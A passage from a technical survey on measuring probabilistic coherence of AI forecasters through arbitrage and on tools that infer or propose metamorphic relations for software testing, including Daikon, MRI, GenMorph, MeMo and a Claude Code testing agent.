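Paleka and colleagues measure an inconsistency by the opponent's profit. This measure would not work if prices stayed fixed, because the opponent could repeat the winning bets forever. Andrews and Sarkar solve this problem by limiting the stakes, while Paleka and colleagues solve it by letting the prices move.

They treat the forecaster as a logarithmic market maker, an automated dealer whose price changes as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The trader gains by moving the price towards what happens and loses by moving it away.

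The arbitrageur picks a new price for every question in the set. For each combination of answers that the logical relation allows, one can add up the arbitrageur's gains and losses across the questions. The lowest of these totals is the guaranteed profit. The arbitrage measure, V, is the highest guaranteed profit that any choice of new prices can achieve:

V = max over new prices, min over allowed outcomes, of the total profit.

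For the negation rule, this has an exact solution. Let a be the forecast for the event and b the forecast for its negation. The arbitrageur's new price for the event is

p = √(a(1 − b)) ÷ [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)],

the new price for the negation is 1 − p, and the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

In the Trump example, a is 0.5 and b is 0.7. The two square roots are √0.15, about 0.387, and √0.35, about 0.592, which add up to 0.979. The new price for a Trump win is therefore 0.387 ÷ 0.979, or about 0.40, and V is −2 ln 0.979, or about 0.043 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The profit is the same whoever wins:

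| Trade | Profit if Trump wins | Profit if someone else wins |
|---|---|---|
| Move "Trump" from 0.5 to 0.396 | −0.234 | +0.190 |
| Move "someone else" from 0.7 to 0.604 | +0.277 | −0.147 |
| Total | +0.043 | +0.043 |

Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a failure if V is at least 0.01, which is about the value for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. In the Trump example, V is more than four times that threshold.

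The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but V is 0.057, over five times its value for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. The higher value makes sense because the first forecast implies odds of about 8 to 1 for the event, while the second implies 99 to 1.

Since V has the same unit for all ten rules, the researchers can average it across them. They also use a statistical measure that compares the size of an inconsistency with the random error an imaginary forecaster would make. This forecaster simulates the world many times and reports how often each event occurs.

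### How well consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known answers to find out whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They collected over 500 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, of which 242 passed their quality checks. They also had a language model write 2,621 questions from news articles, and used 1,000 of them. Articles mostly report things that happened, so nearly all the answers would have been yes if a model hadn't changed key details in the questions, such as names. A search tool then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5%.

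OpenAI's GPT-4o combined these questions into logically related sets. Pairing questions at random can produce absurd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice production. GPT-4o therefore scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each rule that needed more than one base question. After another model call removed faulty sets, most forecasters received 500 sets per rule and answered each question separately.

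Less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The correlation between the average arbitrage measure and the Brier score was 0.62 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for the news questions. For the statistical measure, it was 0.85 and 0.66. Some of this is because better models do better at most things. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The arbitrage measure therefore correlated with accuracy only slightly more strongly than the exam results did, while the statistical measure correlated considerably more strongly. The comparison covers only a dozen or so forecasters.

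The rules also differed a lot in how closely violations tracked forecasting accuracy. On the arbitrage measure, violations of the conditional rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score for the two question sources. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the site questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be more accurate. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model designed for reasoning, failed the negation rule on more than half of the sets from each source.

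### Whether satisfying one rule improves the others

An overseer can test only a limited number of rules, so it would help if a model that improved on some of them became more consistent overall. Fluri and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used the negation and paraphrase rules described above, along with Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). They also used a monotonicity rule based on facts about the world, such as the fact that the men's 100-metre record cannot get slower over time.

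The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. After the first round of tests, they used a new prompt to instruct the models to write the opposite of each question and then answer both together.

| Share of strong violations | Negation | Paraphrase | Monotonicity | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |
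| GPT-4 with the negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | Not tested | 68.6% |

The prompt reduced GPT-4's strong negation violations from 19 to 5 out of 175. Paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 out of 104, and Bayes violations from 30 to 35 out of 51. These increases are small and could easily be chance, but they give no sign of a general improvement. A different prompt, which told GPT-4 to reduce each question to a standard wording before answering, did not even reduce its paraphrase violations.

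Bayes' rule looks much harder than the others in this table, partly because of how Fluri and colleagues scored it. They took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a strong violation. For negation, the forecasts' sum had to differ from 1 by more than 0.2. Paleka and colleagues wanted a common unit partly to avoid this problem.

They also tried a more direct method than prompting. For each question, a program had GPT-4o mini forecast both the question and its negation, calculated the arbitrageur's new prices, and returned the new price for the original question. The program could repeat the procedure on its own output. They tried the same method with paraphrases, with negation and paraphrase together, and with expected evidence. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds, and lower is better in every column.

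| Rule used to adjust forecasts | Negation violation | Conditional violation | Average over ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation nearly eliminated negation violations, but it doubled the conditional violations and made the forecasts less accurate. This is consistent with the proof that coherent forecasts score better in every outcome, because the proof concerns the combined score on all the related questions, while the Brier scores in the table count only the original ones. If a model handles negated questions badly, adjusting for its answer to the negation will make a better answer to the original less accurate.

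Adjusting for expected evidence improved the average on all ten rules, perhaps because it brings in forecasts about other events. Paleka and colleagues had hoped for this but did not consider the evidence clear. They did not test whether GPT-4o mini would have done as well just by thinking about the related questions before answering. Across all their experiments, they found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on rules they had not used for the adjustment.

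### Newer forecasters

More recent models still break the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit per unit staked averaged 0.002 for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

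In further experiments, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence depended heavily on how the questions were asked. It almost disappeared when the researchers asked all 14 questions in one session, and it increased when they added irrelevant remarks to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Random variation explained little, since 95% of the answers were identical on all five runs. An overseer looking for mistakes should therefore ask related questions separately, because a model that sees them together can make its answers consistent.

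The method also works on forecasts whose outcomes are years away. GPT-OSS-120B's answers about a single day's return ten years ahead allowed an average profit of 0.008.

Training can improve a model's overall consistency without improving it on every rule. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster-8B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to make forecasts. Its arbitrage violations on the ten rules of Paleka and colleagues were 15% lower overall after training. They fell by 75% on the "and" rule but rose on the negation rule.

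In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) obtained a larger gain by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They give the example of a forecaster that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this adjustment makes the first forecast, which was correct, less accurate. The evidence the forecaster used for each answer might show which forecast to change.

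Yuan and colleagues' system starts with GPT-5.1, which searches the web and forecasts a group of related questions one at a time. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and their reasoning, and produces new forecasts. The researchers trained this model on past questions to be accurate, to be consistent, and to stay close to the original forecasts. On new questions, it improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced the three kinds of inconsistency they measured by 82% to 90%. Replacing the original forecasts with the nearest consistent ones removed all the inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Without the written reasoning, the researchers' method improved the score by only 2.7%. Some of the benefit probably came from extra computation, since averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts of the same question improved the score by 6.6%.

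Training for consistency can also go wrong. Dragonevskiy trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer factual questions correctly, with an added penalty equal to the profit an opponent could make from its answers. The opponent could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. The median profit on held-out negation questions fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but half the runs collapsed. Some models answered 0.5 to every question, while others gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

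Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements that the opponent could bet on and whose truth was known. With this penalty, 8 of 10 runs met the standard for avoiding collapse. The ten runs also became more consistent on transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C), which was not part of the training, although violations of that rule were already small.

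### Who establishes the relation

Probability theory determines how the correct answers must fit together only after someone has established how the questions are related. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this difficulty by defining their events as ranges of a single number, so anyone can see which ranges overlap. For questions in ordinary language, a person or model has to read the detailed wording. Paleka and colleagues say that only the newest language models of the time could write detailed criteria for a combined question that matched the combined event. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to write their related questions, and a judge model rejected 35 of its 404 sets of supposedly exclusive and exhaustive outcomes.

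It can even be unclear whether two prompts contain the same question. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role. A model in a different role might reasonably give different probabilities.

Oversight is harder when no person knows how two claims are related. Suppose one mathematical conjecture implies another, but nobody has proved the implication. A model that gives the first conjecture a higher probability than the second has made a mistake, but no human would think to compare the two.

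### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a theory of how to assign probabilities to statements of mathematics and logic before all such relations are known. A perfectly coherent reasoner would have to give probability 1 to every theorem immediately, including those with proofs too long for anyone to find. A logical inductor instead assigns a probability to each statement every day, while a separate process gradually proves theorems.

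The traders in this market are computer programs that bet based on the prices. Each program's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days, such as the square or cube. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, considering every outcome that the theorems proved so far still allow. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit them.

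Each trader thus in effect supplies a rule. One program might buy a statement and its negation whenever their prices add up to less than 1. If the sum kept falling noticeably short of 1, the program's winnings would grow forever, so in a logical inductor this must eventually stop. Another program might bet that a related statement is true whenever a certain calculation gives 7. If the pattern is real, the prices come to reflect it without anyone having to specify the relationship to the market, even if proofs of the individual statements take far longer to arrive.

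Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a computer program can produce such prices. It works through a list of all possible traders, brings in more of them each day with limited budgets, and looks for prices at which their combined bets make almost no profit. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, because a trader may still win any finite amount, so the prices can break a rule for any finite number of days. A useful trader may also come very late in the list, and simulating all the traders before it takes an enormous amount of computation. The theory therefore gives an overseer no practical limit on how long a particular mistake can go undetected. Fluri and colleagues similarly note that a program can find easily verified inconsistencies in the limit, but that it is unclear whether it can find the important ones efficiently.

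Practical versions have to restrict the traders because checking for full coherence is NP-complete, and every known method can take impractically long on large sets of statements. Dragonevskiy allows each trader to bet on only a few related statements at a time. If the limit on statements per bet is fixed, the time needed to check all such bets grows only polynomially with the total number of statements.

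In one experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the fixed opponent with a small neural network that had to learn where to bet. It chose from four sets of related statements and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of something else. Its only inputs were the prices and superficial features such as shared words. By the end of training, it placed 75% of its bets on the related sets, up from about 50%. But the training required information about which sets could guarantee a profit, which Dragonevskiy had built into the questions.

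## Rules inferred from what a program does

Most of the rules described so far came from people who knew the subject, the theory behind it or how the questions were related. A computer can instead look for rules by running a program on many inputs and keeping the patterns that hold. This can give testers rules for programs they barely understand, but the patterns describe what the program does, including its faults.

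### Likely invariants

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) introduced Daikon, a tool that looks for invariants, properties that always hold at a particular point in a program. It starts from a list of candidate forms that the researchers wrote, such as "x is never zero", "y = ax + b" and "this list is in ascending order". Daikon runs the program on a set of tests, records the values of the variables, and checks each candidate against them. It drops a candidate at the first counterexample and reports those that pass enough checks.

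One early trial used a textbook program that adds up the N numbers in a list B. The researchers ran it on 100 random lists, each with 7 to 13 numbers between −100 and 100. Daikon correctly reported that the result equals the sum of B. It also reported that N equals the length of B, a necessary condition that the textbook had left out. But it added that N is always between 7 and 13 and that no number is below −100, which describe the tests rather than the program. These extra rules disappeared when the researchers drew the lists from a different distribution.

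For this reason, Daikon's output is a set of "likely" invariants. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a later version with 75 kinds of property. It estimates the probability that a property would hold by chance in random data, and reports the property only if that probability is low enough. This removes coincidences, but not properties that hold only because of a gap in the tests. For a program that stores items in a stack, Daikon reported that the stack never contains a null (empty) item, only because the tests never put one there.

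Daikon's invariants describe single runs, so they are not metamorphic relations, which compare two or more runs. Later tools that infer metamorphic relations depend on the tests in the same way, and people still choose the forms that a rule can take.

### Predicting relations from the structure of the code

In 2013, Kanewala and Bieman used machine learning to predict which relations from a fixed list apply to a function. As Li and colleagues describe the method, a program first draws the function's control-flow graph, a diagram of its steps with arrows to the steps that can come next, and extracts features such as the kinds of steps and the paths through them. A classifier trained on functions with known relations then uses these features to predict which relations the new function should satisfy. For example, if the training functions that add up a list of numbers in a loop give the same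 result when the list is reordered, a new function with a similar loop probably does too.

Kanewala and Bieman tried this on 48 numerical functions, such as averages and distances, and the predicted relations detected most of the mutants. Kanewala and colleagues later made the predictions more accurate by measuring how similar whole graphs are. They also found that the order of a program's steps usually gave better predictions than the way data passes between them.

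The method can only choose from relations that people have listed, and its predictions can be vague. For the sine function, it might predict a relation of the form sin(x) + c₁ sin(x + c₂) = 0 without giving the constants c₁ and c₂. The tester would still have to work out that c₁ is 1 and c₂ is π.

### Searching for equations

A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Search-Based Inference of Polynomial Metamorphic Relations*, introduced a tool called MRI that finds the constants. They had examined 70 published relations and found that 43 were polynomial equations, most of them simple. MRI therefore looks only for simple polynomials. For a function P of one number, its simplest form is

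c₁P(x) + c₂P(ax + b) + d = 0,

where x is the source input and ax + b is the follow-up. With a = 1, b = π, c₁ = c₂ = 1 and d = 0, this becomes sin(x) + sin(x + π) = 0. Another form adds the squares of the two outputs and their product, so it covers relations such as sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1. Inferring a rule then amounts to finding the right constants.

MRI searches for the constants with particle swarm optimisation. It starts with 20 points, each a random choice of the constants. At each of 350 steps, every point moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best position it has reached, and partly towards the best position any point has reached. A position's score is the number of random inputs, out of 100, for which the equation holds. MRI keeps the best result if it scores at least 95. It also stops c₁ and c₂ from both approaching zero, because an equation whose constants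 are all zero is always true and therefore useless. Each search gives at most one relation, so Zhang and colleagues ran 500 for each function. They then tested the relations on many more random inputs and removed those that failed on at least 5% of them.

They applied MRI to 189 functions from four scientific libraries. It found up to 353 relations of the simplest form per function and none for some. The searches took between 10 seconds and 21 minutes per function. Many of the relations were redundant. For the sine function in the Apache library, MRI found 219, but all of them follow from just two:

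sin(−x) = −sin(x)

sin(x − π) = −sin(x).

The sine results probably flatter the method, because Zhang and colleagues had used that function to choose the limits of the search.

Their choice of inputs also creates a problem like Daikon's. All the random inputs, including those used for filtering, were between 0 and 20. For the absolute value function, the relation |x + 1| = |x| + 1 holds on that whole range, so MRI could accept it and the filter could never remove it. But the relation fails for negative numbers such as −3, where the left side is 2 and the right side is 4.

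A later tool, AutoMR, also uses particle swarm search but can find inequalities and polynomials of higher degree. For example, the rule that a larger number has a larger logarithm is an inequality, while sin(3x) = 3 sin(x) − 4 sin³(x) has a cubic term. Both tools score a relation only by how often the program satisfies it, so they cannot select for relations that detect faults.

### How GenMorph works

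Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Generating Metamorphic Relations via Genetic Programming*, introduced GenMorph, which also measures how well a relation detects faults. It works on Java methods (functions) whose inputs and outputs are numbers, true-or-false values, or sequences such as lists and text. It has six steps:

1. A test generator called EvoSuite creates source inputs that exercise as many branches of the code as possible.
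2. Another tool makes mutants of the method.
3. GenMorph chooses a change to the input from a set of templates, such as swapping two inputs, adding a constant to a number, or changing true to false. The researchers based most of the templates on relations that are common in the literature.
4. It runs the original method and the mutants on the source and follow-up inputs, and records the outputs.
5. An evolutionary search looks for a relation between the outputs that the original satisfies and the mutants break.
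6. Two filters test the resulting relations on new inputs and discard any that the original method breaks.

GenMorph repeats steps 3 to 6 with other input changes until its time runs out.

The researchers illustrate the search with a function, pow(k, e), that raises k to the power e. Suppose that GenMorph chooses to reduce the exponent by 1. For k = −128 and e = 2, the original returns 16,384, and for e = 1 it returns −128. One mutant returns −128 both times. The relation

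pow(k, e − 1) = pow(k, e) ÷ k

holds for the original but not for the mutant, so it looks promising. But so does the relation that the two outputs are always different. That relation is invalid, because a correct program returns 1 both times when k is 1. It can also miss the mutant, which returns 2 for 2⁸ and 8 for 2⁷. Both answers are wrong, but they are different.

GenMorph scores candidate relations with two fitness functions. One counts false alarms, which are pairs of inputs on which the original method breaks the relation. The other counts missed faults, which are cases where a mutant gives at least one wrong output but still satisfies the relation. Using only the first would favour relations that are trivially true, such as "the output equals itself", and using only the second would favour relations that are always false, because every mutant breaks them.

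GenMorph's candidate relations are formulas with up to 16 elements, built from arithmetic, comparisons, logical operations such as "and" and "not", and operations on sequences. GenMorph keeps separate populations of 1,000 candidates. In each generation, it recombines parts of existing formulas and makes small random changes, such as adding 0.1 to a constant. Every ten generations, it moves 160 candidates between populations. It selects a relation as a final result only if the relation includes both the source and the follow-up output.

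Ayerdi and colleagues ultimately want relations that raise no false alarms and miss as few faults as possible. Avoiding false alarms comes first because people have to inspect them. Each relation covers only one kind of change to the input, so they expect it to miss some faults, and GenMorph therefore produces several relations for each method.

### Results on 23 Java methods

Ayerdi and colleagues tested GenMorph on 23 methods from three open-source libraries, each with between 8 and 93 lines of code. They ran GenMorph 12 times per method and generated four relations each time. They measured the results using mutants and test inputs that were not used in the search.

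The average mutation score was above 20% for 18 of the 23 methods and above 50% for 10. *GenMorph* (2023), a revised version of the paper, also reports that the tool detected more faults than AutoMR on 9 of 10 methods.

GenMorph's relations also detected faults that ordinary automated tests missed. The test generators EvoSuite and Randoop can write tests that record the output for one input, for example that pow(−128, 2) is 16,384. Adding GenMorph's relations to Randoop's tests increased the number of mutants detected on 7 methods, and adding them to EvoSuite's tests did so on 14. Improvement was possible on only 20 of the 23 methods, because each generator's tests already detected every mutant on the other three. For a method that finds the next prime number, Randoop's tests alone detected 80% of the mutants, and the relations raised this to 95%.

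The candidate relations had all passed every check during the search, but the two filters discarded 57% of them on average across the methods, and more than half on 12 methods. The first filter uses Randoop to generate new inputs. The second, OASIs, searches specifically for an input that breaks the relation. On 17 methods, OASIs found invalid relations that had passed the Randoop filter. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

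| Method | What it does | Relations that passed both filters | Average mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gcd | Finds the greatest common divisor | 90% | 63% |
| meanOf | Averages a list | 88% | 83% |
| pow | Raises a number to a power | 78% | 69% |
| isPrime | Tests whether a number is prime | 32% | 29% |
| isSorted | Tests whether a list is in order | 11% | 18% |
| acos | Calculates the inverse cosine | 5% | 9% |
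| indexOf | Finds one true-or-false list inside another | 4% | 14% |
| log10 | Calculates the logarithm to base 10 | 3% | 6% |

GenMorph did badly on methods with true-or-false inputs or outputs. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that such methods can have properties that seem valid on a wide variety of inputs but don't always hold. For example, isPrime gives the same answer for n and n + 2 for most large random numbers, because most large numbers are not prime, but it gives different answers for 7 and 9.

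Two methods that calculate with decimals, acos and log10, also lost nearly all their relations. This is likely because such calculations can return special values, such as infinity or "not a number". The inverse cosine of 2, for instance, is "not a number", which Java does not treat as equal even to itself, so two such outputs break any relation that requires equal outputs. By contrast, 70% of the relations for the sine function, which also calculates with decimals, passed both filters.

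### When the program is wrong

Both the search and the filters treat the original program's outputs as correct, so if the program has a fault, GenMorph can infer a rule that describes the fault. Ayerdi and colleagues acknowledge that the program's actual behaviour may differ from what was intended, and say that a person may need to check the inferred rules.

The mutant of the power function shows how this could happen. The correct function computes kᵉ by squaring k repeatedly to get k, k², k⁴ and so on, then multiplying together the powers that correspond to a 1 in the binary form of e. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, so 3⁶ is 3² × 3⁴, or 9 × 81 = 729. The mutant lacks the squaring line, so it multiplies by 3 once for each 1 and returns 3 × 3 = 9. In general, it returns k raised to the number of ones in the binary form of e.

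| Exponent e | e in binary | Correct value of 3ᵉ | Faulty function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 27 | 9 |
| 4 | 100 | 81 | 3 |
| 6 | 110 | 729 | 9 |
| 7 | 111 | 2,187 | 27 |

Suppose that this faulty version is the only one a tester has. Doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its binary form and leaves the number of ones unchanged. The faulty function therefore satisfies the relation

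pow(k, 2e) = pow(k, e)

for every k and e. GenMorph could find this relation, because one of its templates multiplies an input by a constant. The filters could not remove it, because no input breaks it. It even detects some mutants of the faulty function. If a further change made the function count the zeros in e instead of the ones, for example, doubling e would change the result.

GenMorph would also reject the correct relation, pow(k, e − 1) = pow(k, e) ÷ k. The faulty function returns 3 for both pow(3, 1) and pow(3, 2), but the relation requires pow(3, 1) to be 3 ÷ 3, or 1. GenMorph would count this violation as a false alarm. If a programmer restored the missing line, the function would return 9 for 3² and 81 for 3⁴, and the inferred rule would flag the corrected program as faulty.

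Better evidence about the program does not solve this problem, because even a proof shows only that the code has a property, not that it should. Ernst and colleagues report that a verification tool could prove over 95% of the properties that Daikon found in some Java programs, but someone could also prove that the faulty power function satisfies the doubling relation.

*Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) points out that several earlier methods for inferring relations, including Kanewala's, assume a correct program. It instead extends Daikon to compare pairs of runs and infers relations from a program known to be faulty, using only tests that the program passes. For the power function, this would keep the correct relation, because the runs that break it would be excluded. It would not remove the doubling relation, since a relation that holds on every run also holds on the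 passing runs. The tester also needs an oracle for those tests to know which ones pass.

People can catch a program's bugs by writing rules based on its purpose instead of its behavior. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, students exposed a bug in published matrix multiplication code because they based their rules on what they knew about matrices. A tool that inferred rules from the same code would have treated its wrong outputs as correct.

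### Detecting changes between versions

An inferred relation can be useful even if it describes a fault, because it can show that a program's behaviour has changed. Suppose programmers rewrite the faulty power function to make it faster, without meaning to change its results. If the new version breaks the doubling relation, it must behave differently from the old one. The programmers then have to decide whether the change is a new fault or an accidental correction.

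Software engineers call this regression testing. Testers can apply a relation to new inputs, while tests that record particular outputs can detect changes only on the recorded inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested MRI's relations by inferring them from version 2.2 of the Apache library and applying them to version 3.2, in which 11 of the functions had different code. They planted 662 faults in the changed lines. After filtering, relations of the simplest form detected 113 of these faults (17%) with no false alarms. Without the filter, 51 of the 58 detections for the base-10 logarithm were false, because the correct new version broke the same relations. Filtering also removed 16.9% of the true detections.

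The overall rate is low mainly because the relations detected only one of the 297 faults in the inverse hyperbolic sine function. The other 296 were in code that runs only when a variable is below 0.167, and Zhang and colleagues think the test inputs probably never reached that code.

Such faults would be hard to detect in any case, because MRI accepts relations that fail on a few inputs. A single violation therefore does not show that the program is faulty, so Zhang and colleagues counted a relation as broken only if at least 5% of the test inputs violated it. A fault that affects 1% of inputs would not reach this threshold. Neither would the largest inconsistencies that Fluri and colleagues found in the chess engine Leela, which occurred in fewer than one position in a thousand.

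### Rules inferred from a model's answers

The experiments with MRI and GenMorph used small functions that always give the same output for the same input. To use such tools on an AI model, someone would have to define suitable changes to a chess position or a forecasting question. The inferred rules would still have the same weakness. Suppose a forecasting model always gives an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.2. A tool given only these answers would infer that the sum should be 1.2, and would then flag a coherent forecaster on every question.

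A systematic mistake like this becomes part of the rule. An occasional mistake can still appear as an exception, but only if the tool accepts the rule, and it might not. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on the four chess rules. If scores that differ by at most 0.05 count as equal, Leela satisfied only colour mirroring often enough to pass MRI's 95% threshold. GenMorph, which allows no exceptions, would reject all four rules.

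The inference tool would thus discard the rules that Leela breaks most often, which expose the most inconsistencies. Fluri and colleagues could treat each large violation as a mistake by Leela because their rules came from chess and from the meaning of an engine's score, but a tool that has only Leela's scores must treat the same violation as evidence against the rule.

If the allowed difference between scores were raised to 0.25, Leela would satisfy all four rules in more than 99% of positions, and a tool with MRI's threshold could accept the rules. The exceptions would be worth investigating because Leela departs from its usual behaviour there, but someone would still have to decide whether the pattern should hold in those positions. A chess player can do this for colour mirroring. If nobody understands the pattern, an exception might be a mistake or a position where the pattern does not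 apply.

An overseer could avoid learning the model's mistakes by inferring rules only from answers that people have checked, then applying those rules to harder questions. But the rules might fail there, as in the absolute value example, where a relation holds on every input from 0 to 20 but fails for negative numbers. A tester can discover that error by trying −3, because anyone can work out the correct answer. Nobody could check answers this way on questions beyond human skill.

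## Rules read from documents or proposed by language models

Comments, manuals and tests usually record what programmers meant a program to do. A rule based on them can therefore contradict what the program does, unlike a rule inferred from the program's behaviour. For example, if the faulty power function has the comment "returns k raised to the power e", a reader can infer that adding 1 to e should multiply the result by k, and the function breaks this rule.

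Documents have errors too. A comment may be out of date, and a programmer may have written a test by copying down whatever the program returned. If the code doesn't match the comment, at least one of them needs fixing, but the tester has to find out which.

### Comments and existing tests

Early tools for reading documentation searched for particular wording. Blasi, Gorla and colleagues (2021) describe *MeMo*, a tool that finds relations in the comments that Java programmers attach to their methods. They read 4,741 sentences from seven projects and collected ten phrases, such as "equivalent", "same as" and "behaves as", that signal that two pieces of code should do the same thing. MeMo looks for sentences that mention a method and contain one of these phrases or one close in meaning.

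For example, one class that keeps a running total has a decrement method with the comment "Equivalent to add(−1)". MeMo turns this into a test that copies the counter, runs decrement on one copy and add(−1) on the other, and checks that the two end up equal. On nine projects, 91% of the relations it produced were correct, and it found 69% of the relations stated in the comments. It handles only equivalences that a programmer has written down.

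Programmers also put relations into their tests, often without thinking of them as relations. One test measures the width of the word "wow" in normal and bold type and checks that the bold version is at least as wide, which makes sense for any text. *MR-Scout* (Xu, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that looks for tests like this, which call methods of one class on at least two inputs and then check a relation between the inputs and outputs. The tool replaces the particular input with a variable, so that a test generator can supply many others, and discards relations that work poorly on new inputs.

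MR-Scout found over 11,000 such tests in 701 open-source projects. Adding tests based on the extracted relations to the programmers' own tests raised the mutation score by 9.4%. But Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MR-Coupler* that this source is limited, because such tests make up only about 1% of all tests and appear in only a fifth of projects.

### Language models as rule-writers

A language model can handle any wording, so nobody has to list phrases in advance. In an early study, *Can ChatGPT advance software testing intelligence?*, Luu, Liu and Chen (2023) asked ChatGPT for metamorphic relations and had experts judge them. Some were correct and new, but most were vague or wrong, especially for systems that nobody had tested this way before.

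Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?*, ran a larger experiment on 37 systems from earlier research. They found that 34% of the relations GPT-3.5 proposed were valid, compared with 50% for GPT-4. Most of the valid ones (83% and 88%, respectively) had not appeared in the earlier studies, so the models were not just repeating published relations. By comparison, 90% of the distinct relations that students wrote in the experiment by Liu and colleagues were valid, although the programs in that experiment were chosen to suit what the students knew.

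A language model's training data contains little about software that is new or private, so Shin, Pastore and colleagues, in *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the requirements documents. A single prompt asking for relations produced nothing meaningful. ChatGPT did better when they had it read the document, pick out the sentences about inputs and outputs, and then rewrite them as relations.

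ChatGPT proposed that adding a search filter in an online shop should either reduce the number of results or make them match the filter more closely. A shop that works correctly can break this rule, because an "in stock" filter changes nothing if every product is in stock. A valid version would require only that a filter never adds results.

Code also contains clues to its purpose, especially in its names. MR-Coupler pairs a method with related ones, such as encryptText with decryptText, and asks a language model what relation should hold between them. For this pair, decrypting an encrypted text should return the original. In one program, this relation exposes a bug where encryptText used a default key instead of the key it received. GenMorph would have discarded the relation, as it does any relation that the program breaks. MR-Coupler's tests detected 22 of 50 real bugs.

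### An agent that writes and runs its own tests

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had a model do every step from reading the code to reporting the bugs. Their agent is a long prompt for Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's Claude models can run commands and edit files. It writes property-based tests, which check a stated property of a program on many generated inputs. Some of these properties are metamorphic relations, while others concern a single output, for example that a distance is never negative.

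The agent first reads the code it has to test, its documentation and the other code that calls it, then proposes properties. The prompt lists common patterns, for instance that decoding an encoded value should return the original, but also includes the instruction "Do not make up properties that you merely think are true." Each property needs support in the documentation, in comments or in how other code uses the function.

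Next, the agent writes tests with Hypothesis, a Python library that generates the inputs and, after a failure, looks for a simpler input that also fails. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the program or the test is wrong. It considers whether the failure happens again, whether a real caller could supply that input, and whether the code is meant to have the property. If it decides the failure is a false alarm, it revises the test and runs it again. Otherwise it writes a bug report, with a short script that reproduces the failure and sometimes a proposed fix.

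Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 reports from 933 modules in 100 Python packages, at an average cost of $5.56 per report. The same model then scored the reports, and Maaz and colleagues read 50 chosen at random from the top 80%. They judged 28 of these (56%) to be real bugs and 16 (32%) to be real and worth reporting. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports, so even experienced programmers can find it hard to say what counts as a bug. After the researchers improved the scoring instructions, 21 reports received full marks, and 18 of those were real bugs.

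One bug was in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which that distribution does not include. The maintainers accepted a fix.

### Unstated intent

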